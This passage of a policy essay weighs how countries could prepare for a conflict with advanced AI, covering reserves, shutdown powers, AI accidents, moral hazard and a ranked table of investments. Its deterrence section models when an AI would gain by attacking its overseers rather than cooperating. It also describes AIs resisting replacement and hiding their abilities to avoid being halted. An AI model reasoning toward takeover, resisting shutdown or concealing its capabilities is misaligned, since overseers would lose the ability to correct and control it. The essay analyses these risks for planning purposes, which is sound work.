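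Preparation might also raise the middle term. Gruetzemacher suggests building robots that stop working unless their hardware regularly receives cryptographic permission from a system that people control. If this kept an AI from seizing a robot army, a quick defeat would be less likely. This would not persuade a sceptic who thinks a superintelligence would find another way.

### If AI accidents become routine

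AI itself might cause many of the smaller disasters. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and too fast for anyone to step in. Companies are now adding AI agents to such systems. Jackson therefore expects "normal AI accidents", most of them far short of a catastrophe, and argues that countries able to limit the damage will gain an advantage over their rivals.

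In Jackson's illustration, one country develops advanced AI first, and a runner-up gets it later but loses 5% less to accidents. Suppose AI brings each country $100 billion a year and accidents cost the leader $90 billion. The leader gains $10 billion a year and the runner-up $14.5 billion. If the runner-up starts three years late, its total gain catches up with the leader's a little under ten years after the leader began. If accidents cost the leader $102 billion, the leader loses money every year while the runner-up still gains a little.

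The runner-up does so well here because accidents cost almost as much as AI earns. If accidents cost the leader only $10 billion, the runner-up would need more than 500 years to catch up, even if its resilience cost nothing. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less when accidents cost little, and notes that most accidents so far have cost little and mainly hurt the people or firms that caused them.

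Many of the measures Jackson recommends would also help in a long conflict. Firms could limit how many orders an agent can place in an hour. Data centres could develop ways to cut off one customer's AI without shutting down everyone else's. Local officials could find out now whether they have the legal power to cut electricity to a data centre. Most of these measures work even if no one knows who caused the trouble, which the players in RAND's exercise found hard to establish. But a hostile AI, unlike an accident, would adapt to the defences against it. Jackson deliberately leaves catastrophes aside and says the argument is not against prevention.

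Jackson's proposals resemble a wider research programme on how society could adapt to AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes a repeating cycle in which people identify a risk, look for responses, carry them out and measure the results. It defines resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of its authors, gives the example of AI-written scam emails. Laws can discourage people from sending them, spam filters can block them, and compensation can help the victims.

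This cycle suits scams because people learn from each wave how to handle the next. In a war with AI, the first failure might do too much damage for people to use what they learned from it. One response is to measure resilience beforehand, as *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes. However, countries' pandemic preparedness scores had no meaningful link with their COVID-19 infections, so a good resilience score may not predict how well a society would cope.

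### Does it take effort away from prevention?

Preparation's side effects on the chance of a conflict matter a great deal in this model. The optimist's programme is worth 0.025% of the stakes, not counting other disasters. If a conflict would otherwise mean losing everything at stake, raising its chance from 5% to 5.025% would cancel that benefit, and lowering it to 4.975% would double it. Critics can therefore defeat the case for the programme by showing that it makes a conflict very slightly more likely.

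The most obvious way this could happen is if preparation draws money and attention away from prevention. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg's *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* gives a reason to pay for both. A threat can cause extinction only if it gets past prevention, then the response, then humanity's resilience. As in the earlier formula with *p* and *Q*, halving the chance that it gets past any one of these halves the total risk. It therefore makes sense to spend wherever the next improvement is cheapest, which is often in a neglected area. But this reasoning considers only extinction, and prevention also stops smaller catastrophes before they do damage, which is a reason to give it a larger share.

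*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compared preparing for a worldwide loss of electricity with research on AI safety. It used two versions of a probabilistic model, one based partly on a poll of conference participants and the other on one team member's estimates. Both gave about 99% confidence that the next dollar would do more good if spent on preparation than on AI safety research. For the 30 millionth dollar, confidence fell to 88% in one version and 50% in the other. In a preprint, Denkenberger and colleagues concluded that AI safety was still more important and deserved more money overall.

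These results depend heavily on opinion and predate today's AI systems, and Denkenberger works for ALLFED, which promotes such preparations. The results also concern cheap measures such as research, planning and backup radios. Denkenberger and colleagues thought storing years' worth of food would cost too much to compete. The study therefore supports spending tens of millions of dollars on neglected plans, but not billions on food stockpiles.

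Money may be less of a constraint than attention. In the economic model in *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI is justified in most scenarios, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. At 1%, a country with a GDP of $500 billion would spend $5 billion a year, which is more than the $2 billion cost of the preparation programme. Few governments spend close to that much, so most could fund both risk reduction and preparation without exceeding the level the model justifies.

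Preparation might take the few specialists who understand both AI and emergencies away from AI safety research, though it wouldn't do so for people who manage grain stores. It would also use some of ministers' limited time. Gruetzemacher recommends resilience partly because it is politically easier than slowing AI development. But a government might do only the easy part, such as handing out leaflets about tinned food, and claim to have dealt with the problem.

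### Would developers take more risks?

Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risks because someone else bears the consequences. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes a small version of this problem in software. If an agent's mistakes are easy to undo, its developers may let it act when it is less sure what the user wants. AI companies might similarly be less careful if they thought society could survive their mistakes.

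People do not always respond to protection by taking more risks. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review by Hedlund, who found that the response depends on how visible the protection is, how well people think it works, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour and how much control they have. AI companies control what they release and have a strong commercial reason to move faster. But they would hardly notice a stockpile of insulin, and it would not protect them from lawsuits. A reliable national system for shutting down rogue agents would be much more visible, and might well encourage a company to release a riskier model.

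Competition is probably a stronger temptation. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development paid more immediately and moved them ahead faster, but it made a setback more likely if they won or tied. Participants who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development, even though they bore the risk of a setback themselves. Real developers may have even less reason to hold back, because the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall mostly on people outside the company.

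Extra risk-taking would not necessarily cancel the benefits. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts and airbags helped, but governments also enforced speed limits and drink-driving laws. A government could likewise combine protection from AI with pressure on developers. It could fund reserves with a charge on AI companies, similar to Finland's charge on fuel and electricity, and raise it after every serious incident. Cold War shelters did little to make the public complacent, but complacency among a few executives is the more relevant danger here.

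### Would it provoke an attack or deter one?

An AI that saw people preparing on a large scale might attack before they finished, for the same reason that people might attack an AI that was growing stronger. Goldstein gives the example of Israel, which bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

Gruetzemacher argues that resilience would deter an AI by making it less certain that its plan would work. The threat of a shutdown must also be credible, which is another reason to build reserves.

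A formula from Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, helps to test this claim. An AI earns one unit of reward in each period that it keeps running, and values each period at 99% of the one before. If people have a 1% chance of shutting it down in each period, it can expect about 50 units from cooperating:

1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.

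If the AI takes over, nobody can ever shut it down, and it can expect 99 units minus whatever it loses in the fight. It therefore does better to attack unless it would lose more than about 49 units in the fight.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which leaves out the uncertainty that Gruetzemacher's argument depends on. Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability *q*, a failed attack gains the AI nothing, and fighting has no other downside for it. The AI should then attack if 99 × *q* is greater than 50, so *q* must be above about 51%. If people have a 5% chance of shutting the AI down in each period, cooperating is worth only 17 units, and it should attack if *q* is above 17%.

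Resilience could affect both the AI's chance of winning and its risk of being shut down. Suppose it cuts the chance of winning from 60% to 30%. An AI with a 1% risk of shutdown would have attacked before and would now hold back, as Gruetzemacher predicts. But if confidence in their reserves leads leaders to shut down systems on weak evidence, the risk might rise to 5%, and the AI would attack anyway. An AI that knew it would be replaced in the next period would have almost nothing to lose, and should attack if its chance of winning were over 1%. Gruetzemacher also accepts that systems facing replacement may take significant risks.

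Deterrence therefore requires people to threaten a shutdown if an AI attacks, and to convince it that they will leave it running if it does not. The promise may be harder to make credible than the threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that some commitments are believable only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand decisions to machines. An automatic shutdown rule would be believable for this reason, but nobody could stop it if it misfired. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) warns against halting an AI just for being highly capable, since every capable AI would then have a reason to hide its abilities.

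Deterrence would also weaken over time. In Mohseni's model, an AI that does not care about people will leave them as well off as they were before AI only while they have enough leverage over it. Suppose people need 30% of all resources to be that well off. If 20% of the AI's output depends on their help and they could destroy another 15%, their leverage is 35%, which is enough. If the AI becomes ten times as productive and people can still do only the same amount of damage, they could destroy just 1.5% of its output. Their leverage would fall to 21.5%, which is too little. Mohseni concludes that leverage gives people time to align AI but cannot replace alignment.

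Medicine stocks and hand pumps are less provocative than off-switches because they are useful in any emergency and do not directly weaken an AI. Goldstein also cites research suggesting that gradual changes in power leave more room for bargaining than sudden ones. A country could therefore build up its supplies steadily as part of ordinary emergency planning. This would also avoid adding to public discussion of a war with AI. Such discussion may do harm. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that writing about misaligned AI can be self-fulfilling, because models learn from it.

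### What to build first

The table ranks the main investments for a rich country. Costs are per resident over ten years. Low means under $10, medium means $10 to $50, and high means more than $50. The cost figures are rough guesses, except those for grain and the electricity grid.

| Rank | Investment | Where it would help | Time to build | Cost | Dependence on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decision rules, legal powers and exercises | Nearly every emergency | Months | Low | None |
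| 2 | Manual controls and backup power for water and hospitals | Blackouts, cyberattacks, wars, storms | One to three years | Medium | None |
| 3 | Medicine stocks and lists of people who need treatment | Pandemics, wars, trade failures, shutdowns | Months to two years | Medium | None |
| 4 | Radio and warnings that people can verify | Nearly every emergency | Months to two years | Low | None |
| 5 | Automatic limits and cut-offs for AI agents | AI accidents, early stages of a conflict | Months to two years | Low to medium | Low, if they are simple |
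| 6 | Local hubs, volunteers and household supplies | Nearly every emergency, mainly the first days | One to three years | Low | None |
| 7 | Spare transformers and a hardened grid | Long blackouts, solar storms, wars | Three to ten years | High | Low |
| 8 | A year's grain | Long shutdowns, wars, failed harvests | Five to ten years | High | None |
| 9 | Defences run by capable AI | Possibly many conflicts | Unknown | Unknown | Complete |

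The ranking gives most weight to the range of emergencies in which an investment would help, so optimists and sceptics can agree on the first few rows even if they disagree about how long a conflict would last. Decision rules come first because they are cheap, the other investments depend on them, and Somani and colleagues found that governments still lack a clear threshold for acting.

Speed comes next, because nobody knows how much time is left, and a ten-year programme gives an AI more time to attack before the work is finished. Cost matters most in the lower rows. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate of about $20 billion for protecting the US grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses. That is about $60 per American, and protection against cyberattacks would cost more. The wheat reserve and its storage would cost about $110 per person.

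Dependence on AI is a serious drawback in any system that keeps people alive. A water supply that relies on an AI system could fail when people have to switch that system off. AI is still worth using to find software weaknesses today, as Britain's pilot projects have done, because engineers can check and fix each one before a conflict begins. AI-run defences should come last because people would have to trust them during the conflict.

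Grain's place in the table is the most debatable. Gruetzemacher would start with food, but a full year's grain is near the bottom of the table because it is expensive, slow to build up and useful mainly in the longest emergencies. Rationing plans and lists of each shop's customers cost very little and belong at the top with the decision rules. A country that imports most of its food, or expects a shutdown to last many months, would have good reason to rank grain above the grid.
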